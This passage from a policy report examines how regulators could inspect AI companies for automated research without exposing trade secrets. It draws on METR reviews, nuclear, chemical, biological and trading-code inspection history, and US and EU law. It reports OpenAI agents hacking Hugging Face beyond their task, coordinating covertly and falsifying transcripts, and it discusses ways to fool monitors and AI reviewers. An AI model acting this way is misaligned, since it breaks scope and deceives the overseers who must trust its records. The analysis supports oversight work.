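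One of METR's objections depended on technical details. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals of its own because its training and capabilities were similar enough to its predecessor's. Anthropic then told METR privately how the scale and training had changed. Partly because of this information, METR concluded that the changes might be large enough to weaken the argument. METR published the objection but kept the training details private, rewording the text to reveal less about the changes.

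METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised Anthropic's staff survey. Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 participants thought the model met the threshold, which was roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had at first answered differently, and Anthropic had gone back to them. METR learned by corresponding with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. This required access to the company but not to a training recipe. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence from outside the report. It wanted Anthropic's future reports to include evidence such as research spending and algorithmic efficiency, both of which are coarse measures.

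For both reviews, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic redact the text and veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and it redacted nothing in the review on automated research. METR could tell the public that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if one had never appeared. But METR saw mainly what Anthropic chose to show it, and an inspector looking for a breach would need to choose the documents.

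METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used a similar arrangement with more access. The participating companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report.

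### Why the Hugging Face investigators needed the messages

In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a test of hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of what the agents were doing. OpenAI later let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigate.

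*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' six days on OpenAI's premises. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, first to explain how it had put the data together and then to provide a more complete set.

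Counts alone would have shown that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were using an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Those counts show that OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but not what the agents were trying to do. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' messages and reasoning that their main aim was to understand how the test would be scored, not to steal the answers. They also found that some agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway.

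The messages also showed how the agents organised themselves. In a random sample of 30 agent runs, 9 had received assignments, directly or through other agents, from a single coordinating agent. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 15 to 49 per cent, but even at the lower figure, one agent would have been directing many others. An inspector enforcing a limit on unsupervised research would want to know this, but could not learn it from the start and end times of 1,200 agent jobs.

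The same material contained secrets. OpenAI withheld figures on the length of the transcripts and part of one agent's name because they involved intellectual property. A name can reveal a recipe, as the invented job name "maths-20pct-last-tenth" would have. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI could redact anything not already public except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators write that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

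Neither assumption behind the sampling calculation fully held. The data did not include all of the agents' activity, and agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though only on a small scale. A company can therefore hand over its transcripts honestly and still mislead an inspector. Comparing the transcripts with machine records that agents can't alter would help.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators answered seven agreed questions. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, readers complained that the investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said the model was not available to its own researchers either.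 One reader refused to call the report independent because OpenAI could edit it and decline to invite anyone next time.

The investigators partly concede the second point. They knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and they write that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

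### Evaluators with a desk at the company

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The clearest terms so far are those Anthropic announced for METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

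Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can still require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute the redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the model's internal design) remain off limits, although CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* limits the last category to "certain model architecture details".

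This exclusion would matter little under an agent cap or an approval rule, because an inspector can establish who did the work without knowing the model's design. It would leave a large gap under a content ban, because a better architecture can be one of the most valuable discoveries. The published list of exclusions doesn't include training recipes or data mixes, so METR's staff may well see parts of them.

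Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute. A Reuters report carried by NDTV says that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaking trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks.

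Anthropic still chooses its evaluators and pays some of them. It will directly fund the work of the consultancy Accenture, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

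As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published comparable terms for embedded evaluators, but it has given outsiders access for particular tasks. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring internal agents and had found new vulnerabilities.

### Can an AI do the reading?

An AI system could read every transcript and release only its conclusions. Scher proposes that AI reviewers screen all the code at high-risk organisations, and perhaps experiment logs and research documents. They might report that some code contains a new training algorithm without showing human inspectors how it works. People would read the material only when necessary. Scher considers automated methods of this kind the best way to monitor known companies.

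Even a short finding can reveal something. An inspector who reads that a named team has written a new training algorithm learns that the company has probably made a discovery. A finding with only a job number and "breach" or "no breach" would reveal less.

The larger problems are technical. Inspectors would have to verify that the right review takes place every time it should, on the code the company actually uses. They would also need to know that the AI reviewer is competent, that nobody can trick it with hidden instructions, and that it isn't sabotaging the inspection. Scher lists these problems but does not claim to have solved them.

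The Hugging Face investigation shows that a reviewer can fail without anyone attacking it. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". One agent did not make clear that the behaviour it described was malicious and deceptive. A second agent, asked to check the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. The investigators found no specific evidence that either agent had played down the deception on purpose. As a LessWrong reader pointed out, they mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident.

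METR recommended in its sabotage review that Anthropic use several different models for important checks, ideally with people verifying their judgements. Inspectors could also measure how much an AI reviewer misses by reading a random sample of the jobs it passed. If they read 300 and find no breach, probably fewer than about 1 per cent of the passed jobs are breaches. False alarms reduce secrecy as well as taking up time, because people have to read lawful jobs to clear them. If the reviewer wrongly flags 1 per cent of 30,000 jobs, that means reading 300 of them.

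### What inspectors need to hide

A company that has a copy of the AI reviewer can test its code against it until the code passes. Inspectors therefore have secrets to protect too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that most plans for outside evaluation protect only the company. They call $P_M$ the information that a model's owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. $P_E$ and $R_M$ are the same things the other way round. There is a mutual privacy problem when

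$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$$

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide.

They illustrate the danger with Volkswagen, whose cars' software recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, and controlled emissions properly only during the test. Similarly, an AI company that knew inspectors always read jobs using more than 1,000 GPUs could keep its forbidden jobs at 900.

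The company wants to be sure that inspectors stay within the agreed limits. It could watch what they open, but that would show it which jobs they suspect. METR's staff at Anthropic use Anthropic's hardware, so Anthropic could presumably see much of what they look at. Inspectors could open 600 transcripts and read only 300 of them closely, to make it harder to guess what they are looking for.

Bucknall and colleagues discuss three solutions that are more thorough. A neutral intermediary could see everything and tell each side only what it needs to know, but both sides would have to trust it, and the company would have to give up some control. Cryptographic proofs can show a claim is true without revealing the data behind it, but work on using them for audits has so far protected only the company. Secure areas on chips could hide each side's data from the other, but an early demonstration could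 only run standard tests and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

One objection is that a company can help evaluators more if it knows their methods. Anthropic said after an early audit that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that companies could instead give evaluators more information, even if the evaluators then have to rediscover some things themselves. Independence seems even more valuable in an inspection, where the company may have broken the rule.

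### Opening the whole company

AI Frontiers proposes "whole-lab inspection", which would give inspectors broad access from the start instead of expanding it in stages. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies, with read-only access to internal communications, work logs, code and records of compute use. They could also question employees and examine the hardware. They would see about as much as a company's head of information security does.

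The plan makes little attempt to protect secrets, on the grounds that states can steal them anyway. "Read-only" access prevents inspectors from tampering with the company's systems, but they can remember what they read. The advantage is that inspectors don't have to wait for a trigger, and they could compare the list of jobs with the code, the chat messages and the chips, which would make it much harder for a company to leave jobs off the list. AI Frontiers adds that companies already save logs of their experiments and often record employees' screens and keystrokes, so inspectors could start without new technology.

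Even with this kind of access, inspectors might not recognise a breach. OpenAI had access to all its own systems in July and did not notice that hundreds of its agents were attacking another company, although AI Frontiers argues that human inspectors would find it largely trivial to spot forbidden research. Inspectors would also have too much to read, so AI Frontiers suggests that they use the company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search for possible violations. This would bring back the problems of AI reviewers.

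Whole-lab inspectors would also begin with coarse records. To limit automated research, AI Frontiers proposes that they look at the jobs that use the most compute, limit how long agents work alone, monitor the compute used for internal inference and stop AI systems from starting training runs. Inspectors could do all of this with accurate organisational records, except for deciding whether a large job is capabilities research. The extra access mainly protects against false records, but it would also let a rival state's inspectors read the recipes every day, even when they suspected nothing.

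## How have inspectors of other secret technologies worked?

Governments have argued since at least the 1970s about how much of a secret technology inspectors may see. Makers of uranium centrifuges and of chemicals eventually let inspectors in under agreed limits. Plans to inspect biological facilities and to read trading firms' source code both failed, and opponents of both cited commercial secrets among their reasons.

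### Centrifuge halls

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, 3 to 5 per cent of the uranium in fuel for most power stations, and about 90 per cent of weapons-grade uranium. One machine separates very little, so operators pipe many together into a cascade and pass the uranium through as a gas. The secret was the design of the machines and their arrangement. The fear was that a plant built to make reactor fuel would make bomb material, since the same machines can do both. Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues (2009), in *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay of UF6 Feed, Product*, estimate that reaching 90 per cent from reactor fuel at 3.5 per cent takes only about a third of the effort of reaching it from natural uranium.

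The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons, wanted its inspectors to enter the cascade halls of uranium enrichment plants. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview by the US government laboratory PNNL, an IAEA negotiator recalls that the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands refused to let them in. Inspectors could work outside the halls, but from there they could not rule out that the plant was diverting material or enriching uranium to higher levels. Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017) reports that such disputes delayed a common approach for over a decade.

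That project began in November 1980 and brought together the IAEA, the European inspectorate Euratom and six countries that had the technology: Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia. At first, West Germany and Japan disagreed with the United States about whether inspectors should look for undeclared material. Walker found in released government papers that by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared the Dutch would make their own deal for Almelo.

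In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (1981), an American contribution, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues narrowed 290 combinations of instruments, places and aims to ten candidate strategies. One idea was to keep inspectors out of the sensitive areas and have plant staff carry sealed radiation detectors around for them. But the inspectors would have needed to verify from outside where each detector was and whether the staff were using it properly, and Gordon and colleagues doubted that this was practical.

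*Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel) reports that the participants settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" after two and a half years. *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer, 2014) explains that inspectors come at random times and the operator must let them into the cascade hall within two hours of a request, under negotiated procedures that protect the design. Inspectors make 4 to 12 of these visits a year at plants below a certain size, roughly enough to fuel seven or eight large reactors.

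Most of the checking takes place outside the hall. Uranium arrives in steel cylinders and leaves in others, some with the enriched product and the rest with the leftovers, or "tails". Inspectors weigh a sample of cylinders and measure the uranium-235 in them. Leaving aside what is still in the pipes, an honest plant's figures satisfy

$$F = P + W \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_F F = x_P P + x_W W$$

where $F$, $P$ and $W$ are the weights of uranium in the feed, product and tails, and each $x$ is the share of uranium-235 in that material.

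Suppose an operator feeds in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which contains 7.11 kg of uranium-235, and declares 111 kg of product at 4 per cent and 889 kg of tails at 0.3 per cent. If the operator has secretly made and removed 1 kg at 90 per cent, the total weight is short by only 0.1 per cent, which weighing might not detect. But the uranium-235 is short by 0.9 kg, about an eighth of the total, and an inspector can discover this without knowing how a centrifuge works.

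In the hall of a uranium enrichment plant, inspectors look mainly at the pipes. According to IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, they check for undeclared points where uranium could be fed in or withdrawn, undocumented pipes leaving the area, and changes to the declared piping. The plant can set a fixed route from which inspectors can see the pipes but not the machines, and can use covers where keeping inspectors out of a spot would not be enough. The most sensitive drawings can stay on site, in a store sealed by both the IAEA and the state.

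Boyer and colleagues found the IAEA still using this approach in 2009, with some improvements, but described two weaknesses. One is measurement error, which grows in absolute terms with the size of the plant. The IAEA counts material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb. In a large modern plant whose measurements are accurate to 0.2 per cent, the alarm level for enriched product was about 1.9 significant quantities a year, and an operator who took that much would still have an even chance of going undetected.

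The other weakness was that the 1983 approach did not cover undeclared feed. If an operator secretly brings in extra uranium and takes out the product, the accounts still balance because neither appears in them. The IAEA later added random inspections and a "mailbox", where operators report each cylinder they fill, typically within a day, and can't withdraw the entry. The cylinder then stays in a known place for an agreed time in case inspectors choose to check it. An operator who left a cylinder off the list would risk an inspector finding it there.

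Occasional visits may also be too infrequent for the largest plants. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) calculates what would happen if an operator repiped one of a large plant's eight units to make weapons-grade uranium. Starting with ten days' stock of reactor-grade material, the plant could produce 17 significant quantities, each roughly enough for a bomb, in a month, not counting the time spent repiping. An inspector who came monthly might arrive after the uranium had gone. The paper recommends permanent monitors on the pipes that connect a whole unit to its feed and withdrawal stations, where they can measure enrichment without exposing the centrifuges. But an operator could defeat these monitors by announcing that the unit was closed for maintenance, so an inspector might still have to visit.

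An employee, not an inspector, committed the best-known theft of centrifuge designs. A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the Almelo project, took designs to Pakistan in the mid-1970s, years before the six countries agreed to admit IAEA inspectors to the halls. His network later supplied other countries.

### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Inspectors want to know whether a plant is making a chemical weapon or supplying ingredients to somebody who is. The company being inspected wants to protect its formulas, production methods and customers' names.

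The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows the OPCW's inspectorate to require only the minimum information it needs to do its work. The host government may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. Inspectors must work as unintrusively as their task allows and consider the host's proposals for protecting secrets, but they need not accept a proposal that would defeat the purpose of the visit.

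For the most intrusive inspections, the treaty provides for "managed access", under which the host may clear papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to use other means to settle the concern that prompted the inspection.

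Samples are a particular worry because a full chemical analysis could reveal to a competitor what a company makes and how. The host may therefore restrict the analysis to whether the sample contains chemicals on the treaty's lists of weapons and their ingredients, or what these break down into, so that the inspector learns little else about it.

This method protects secrets, but it works only if governments have already written down what they are looking for. The treaty forbids any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, whether or not it is on the lists. The Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned several people in Salisbury, England, in 2018, were added to the lists only in 2020, so a test restricted to listed chemicals could have missed them before then.

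The treaty's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The treaty's Executive Council can block a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The host must admit the inspectors to the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

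No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The threat may have deterred cheating, and routine visits and private questions may have settled most doubts. But a government that requests an inspection publicly accuses another state, may have to reveal intelligence to justify the accusation, and will look foolish if inspectors find nothing. Even when Syria used chemical weapons after joining the treaty in 2013, other members relied on special fact-finding missions instead. Similarly, a regulator that reserves content-level access for cases of strong suspicion may never use it, because asking for access would mean accusing a powerful company. This is a reason to let some incidents trigger access automatically.

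### The biological protocol that failed

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. The 2001 draft would have required governments to declare some of their biological facilities and let inspectors visit a random selection of them. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001, and the talks collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

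The American negotiator gave the reasons in a speech to the other delegations, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001). Some concerned secrets, which for a biological company range from the layout of its equipment to its total capacity. A competitor who knows the capacity can estimate the size of the company's market and its profits. The draft allowed a company to hide things during a visit, but Mahley said that inspectors might still infer secrets from what they saw. A company that hid a lot would also look suspicious, and a rival could exploit that by spreading false allegations. The United States, which had the largest declared biodefence programme, also feared for its military secrets.

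Mahley argued at least as strongly that the visits would find almost nothing. Only a limited number of chemical plants can make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and they are easy to recognise because the substances are toxic and corrosive. Governments can list them all, and an unlisted one is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons work. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant sites, and they kept changing. Inspectors would visit a few sites chosen at random from an almost random selection, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not give reliable information.

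The two arguments support each other, because a company might reasonably risk some of its secrets for a visit that is likely to expose a weapons programme, but not for one that will probably find nothing.

Most other governments thought the draft was worth having. Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*, counted statements of support on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states in the two days before Mahley spoke. The three British scholars called the US decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments" in the title of their first reply, *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001). James Leonard, a former American ambassador, had told Congress two weeks before Mahley's speech that the protocol was clearly imperfect but would still make the United States safer. Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001)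 comes from the same hearing.

The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001), a journal on chemical and biological weapons, argued that other countries would generally find it reassuring if a government routinely declared where it did biodefence work and what the work was in general terms, but that the same facts would do damage if they came out only through a leak. A government can make such declarations without describing individual experiments.

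Supporters could also point to the practice inspections that Britain and several other countries held at biological facilities during the 1990s. Those countries reported that managed access could protect commercial secrets. The inspections do little to answer Mahley's other argument, though, because the hosts cooperated and had nothing to hide. They could not show whether inspectors would have caught a host that was hiding something.

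The talks might well have failed even without the American decision. Some governments were holding out for an end to export controls on biological technology, and Mahley quoted one delegation that wanted to delete the references to companies' confidential information. The convention's members have not agreed on an inspection system since.

### Trading firms' source code

Of the four cases, trading software is the closest to AI research. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American markets in futures, contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Many firms trade by algorithm, using programs that place orders in fractions of a second. A faulty program can disrupt a whole market before anyone stops it. The program is also often the firm's most valuable secret, because a competitor who has it can copy the strategy or trade against it.

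In 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. It would have required registration of more firms, testing, certification, and controls on orders before they reached the market (CFTC, 2021). Firms would also have had to keep a repository of their source code that CFTC staff could inspect without a subpoena, according to Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal; Proposes Principles-Based Electronic Trading Risk Framework*. A subpoena is a formal legal order to hand over evidence, and the recipient can contest it in court, so without one firms would have had less chance to object before CFTC staff saw their code.

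The first version drew 54 comment letters, and the CFTC (2020) lists opposition to the source-code provisions among the main complaints. In November 2016 the agency offered a compromise that would have required the commissioners themselves to authorise each demand for code. The revised rules drew another 27 letters, and the CFTC (2020) records complaints that they were too prescriptive, could duplicate existing controls and would cost more than they were worth. The trade association FIA reported that one commissioner, Brian Quintenz, called the plan to obtain code without a subpoena "likely unconstitutional", but no court ever ruled on it.

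The commission withdrew the proposal in June 2020, over the dissent of Commissioner Rostin Behnam. In its official notice, the CFTC (2020) rejected compulsory production of source code without a subpoena as a response to the risk.

The replacement, which the CFTC adopted in December 2020, puts the duties on exchanges. Eventus (2020), which sells software for monitoring trades, lists its three principles: an exchange must have rules to prevent and limit disruptions from electronic trading, apply controls to electronic orders before they trade, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

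None of this requires a regulator to read a trading program. If an exchange rejects every order above 1,000 contracts, it stops a runaway program whether the cause is a typing error or a flawed strategy. The rule is less useful for finding a fault before it causes trouble, or for working out afterwards why a program went wrong. For those purposes, the CFTC can still seek the code by subpoena in an investigation, although firms kept it out of routine inspections.

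The exchange is a convenient place for such controls because every order has to pass through it. The closest thing in automated AI research is a company's system for allocating GPUs. An agent can't start a large experiment without it, so a regulator could require a limit or human approval there. But the company runs that system itself and may have reason to hide its own mistakes, whereas an exchange usually has no stake in hiding a trading firm's mistakes.

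### Uranium leaves a trace, and an idea may not

Centrifuge inspectors can track uranium because whatever enters the plant either leaves or is still there, so a shortage needs an explanation. Copying an idea leaves no such shortage. A standard cylinder of enriched uranium also holds more than two tonnes, while the result of the imagined agent's night of research is a short phrase, "from 8 to 20 per cent, in the last tenth".

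| Breach | Trace it leaves | What inspectors must know to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Making weapons-grade uranium | Uranium particles; a shortage in the accounts | The enrichment that the operator declared |
| Making a nerve agent | The chemical and what it breaks down into | The list of banned chemicals |
| Developing a biological weapon | Often organisms and equipment with lawful uses too | What the work is for |
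| Running a disruptive trading program | Orders at the exchange | The limits on orders |
| Letting agents start training runs without approval | Busy GPUs; a job with no matching approval | Which actions need approval |
| Finding a forbidden training method | Perhaps a few lines of text, or only a memory | Which methods are new, and what they do |

GPU-hours are the nearest equivalent to uranium in an AI company, because a given number of chips can supply only so many. But while a measurement of 90 per cent enrichment at a fuel plant is by itself evidence of a breach, whatever the operator says the material is for, a measurement of 2,560 GPU-hours is evidence only if the law limits GPU-hours. The centrifuge inspectors' methods therefore suit an agent cap much better than a content ban.

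Even an agent cap would suffer from measurement error, probably more severely. In a company with 100,000 chips, an error of 0.2 per cent is 200 chips, which is 25 times the eight chips that were enough for many of the methods in Barnett's study.

The mailbox would transfer rather well. A company could file a short entry for each agent job as it starts, which it couldn't later change or withdraw. To find jobs the company left out, inspectors would still have to check the list against the chips, just as the IAEA checks an operator's declarations against its own measurements.

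Short-notice inspections would be harder to adapt to AI companies. Two hours' notice gives a uranium enrichment plant little time to remove hidden pipes, and particles of enriched uranium stay on surfaces, where inspectors can collect them with a cloth. An AI company could delete an agent's transcript in seconds. Surprise visits would therefore achieve little unless the company's computers had already recorded the evidence somewhere the company could not alter it.

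For inspectors, AI research is more like chemistry at large scale and more like biology at small scale. Data centres that can train a frontier model are few, expensive and hard to hide, like the plants that make dangerous chemicals, so a government could list and visit them all. But experiments on eight chips could take place in thousands of companies and universities, where Mahley's objection would apply almost word for word. Inspectors would learn many innocent secrets there and have little chance of finding the discovery they were looking for.

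## What may regulators demand today, and how is it protected?

None of today's AI laws requires a company to report whether people or AI did its research, because legislators wrote them to prevent catastrophes and inform customers. American states get short summaries that the companies write themselves. The European Union can ask for something close to a training recipe, but only for models that a company offers there.

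| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | What an authority can get about internal AI use |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Risk reports; reports of incidents |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Audits |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Training methods and data, further information, source code |
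| FRONTIER Act (US) | Before House committees | Confidential summaries; reports of incidents |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (US) | Introduced in June 2026 | Reports on internal models that can automate AI research |

### Summaries for the states

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

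Charnock and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum content for the summaries. The company in the imagined night could report that its agents start small training runs without approval and that it considers the risk low. The Office couldn't check this against the approval log, because the law gives it no power to inspect. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

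"Catastrophic risk" also has a narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a biological, nuclear or similar weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A company could hand all its research to AI agents and have little to report, as long as it believed that doing so created no such risk.

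California law gives secrets a good deal of protection. Companies may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The internal-use summaries go only to the Office, which must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The public can't obtain them under the state's public records law.

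Companies must also report a "critical safety incident", normally within 15 days. IFP says neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. But a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts, so California could at least have argued that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the incident.

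The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A data mix that saves 2 per cent of a $1 billion training run is worth $20 million, so a company might prefer the fine to the risk of a leak.

SB 53 adds whistleblower protection mainly for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The duty engineer who approved the larger runs might not qualify. He would then have to rely on California's older law, which protects any employee who reports a violation.

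New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It places oversight in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Illinois' SB 315 adds required audits from 2028, whereas SB 53 only makes large developers describe how they use outside assessors. How much Illinois will learn about automated research depends on what the auditors may inspect. If they only check whether a company follows its own safety plan, a company whose plan lets agents start any training run will pass.

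### What the European Union can ask for

The EU AI Act requires much more technical detail. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU generally has to keep the documentation listed in the Act's Annex XI and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation covers the model's architecture and size, the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the compute used, and how the company obtained, selected and cleaned its data. The documentation for the model produced in the imagined night would probably have to mention the extra worked mathematics, but it is less clear whether it would have to include the figures of 8 and 20 per cent.

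Article 91 lets the Commission demand this documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether the company complies with the Act. If that is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint outside experts and ask for access to the source code. If a company refuses or misleads the Commission, it can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

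The EU can already request recipe-level information, but it is unclear whether it has done so. The Act does not require the Commission to announce its requests, so the absence of public reports would be little evidence that it has made none.

The Commission would also need a reason connected with the Act, which does not limit automated research. It might find one in the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, since the Act's preamble mentions models "training other models" as a possible source of such risks. Timing is a bigger difficulty, because the Act mostly applies to models that companies put on the market, and its preamble leaves out some models used purely for internal processes. A laboratory could therefore use an unreleased model for research for months before the Commission had a clear right to ask about it. Once the laboratory put a successor on sale, the Commission could ask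 how it had been trained, but the research would already be over.

Article 78 protects the information the Commission receives by requiring officials and outside experts to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must protect it against hackers, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Under Annex XI, the documentation stays with the company until a regulator asks for it, so the AI Office doesn't automatically accumulate companies' know-how.

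The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, comes closer to covering automated research. Under its Measure 7.1, a company's report on a model must describe how the company has used the model, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". One company might report that its agents help with coding, and another that they design and run most experiments without supervision. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code doesn't specify how much detail to give about internal use.

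Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues try to fill this gap in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy guide that proposes a single reporting standard for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code. They want a company to report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and to argue in the report that this use is safe. They would have the company share most information about threats from its own staff only with regulators.

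A quarterly summary can reach regulators well after a company has announced a model it was already using internally. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If a company started using such a model on 2 January and announced it on 13 February, a summary due on 31 March would reach California more than six weeks after the announcement. If the report were instead due when internal use began, it would arrive in time for a regulator to ask questions, though it could not yet describe what the model had done.

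### Two bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would set nationwide requirements similar to SB 53's. According to IFP, developers would periodically send the Department of Commerce a confidential summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict internal use of a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary by one of the bill's sponsors (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The Secretary would need evidence for that finding, and a company's own summary is unlikely to provide it.

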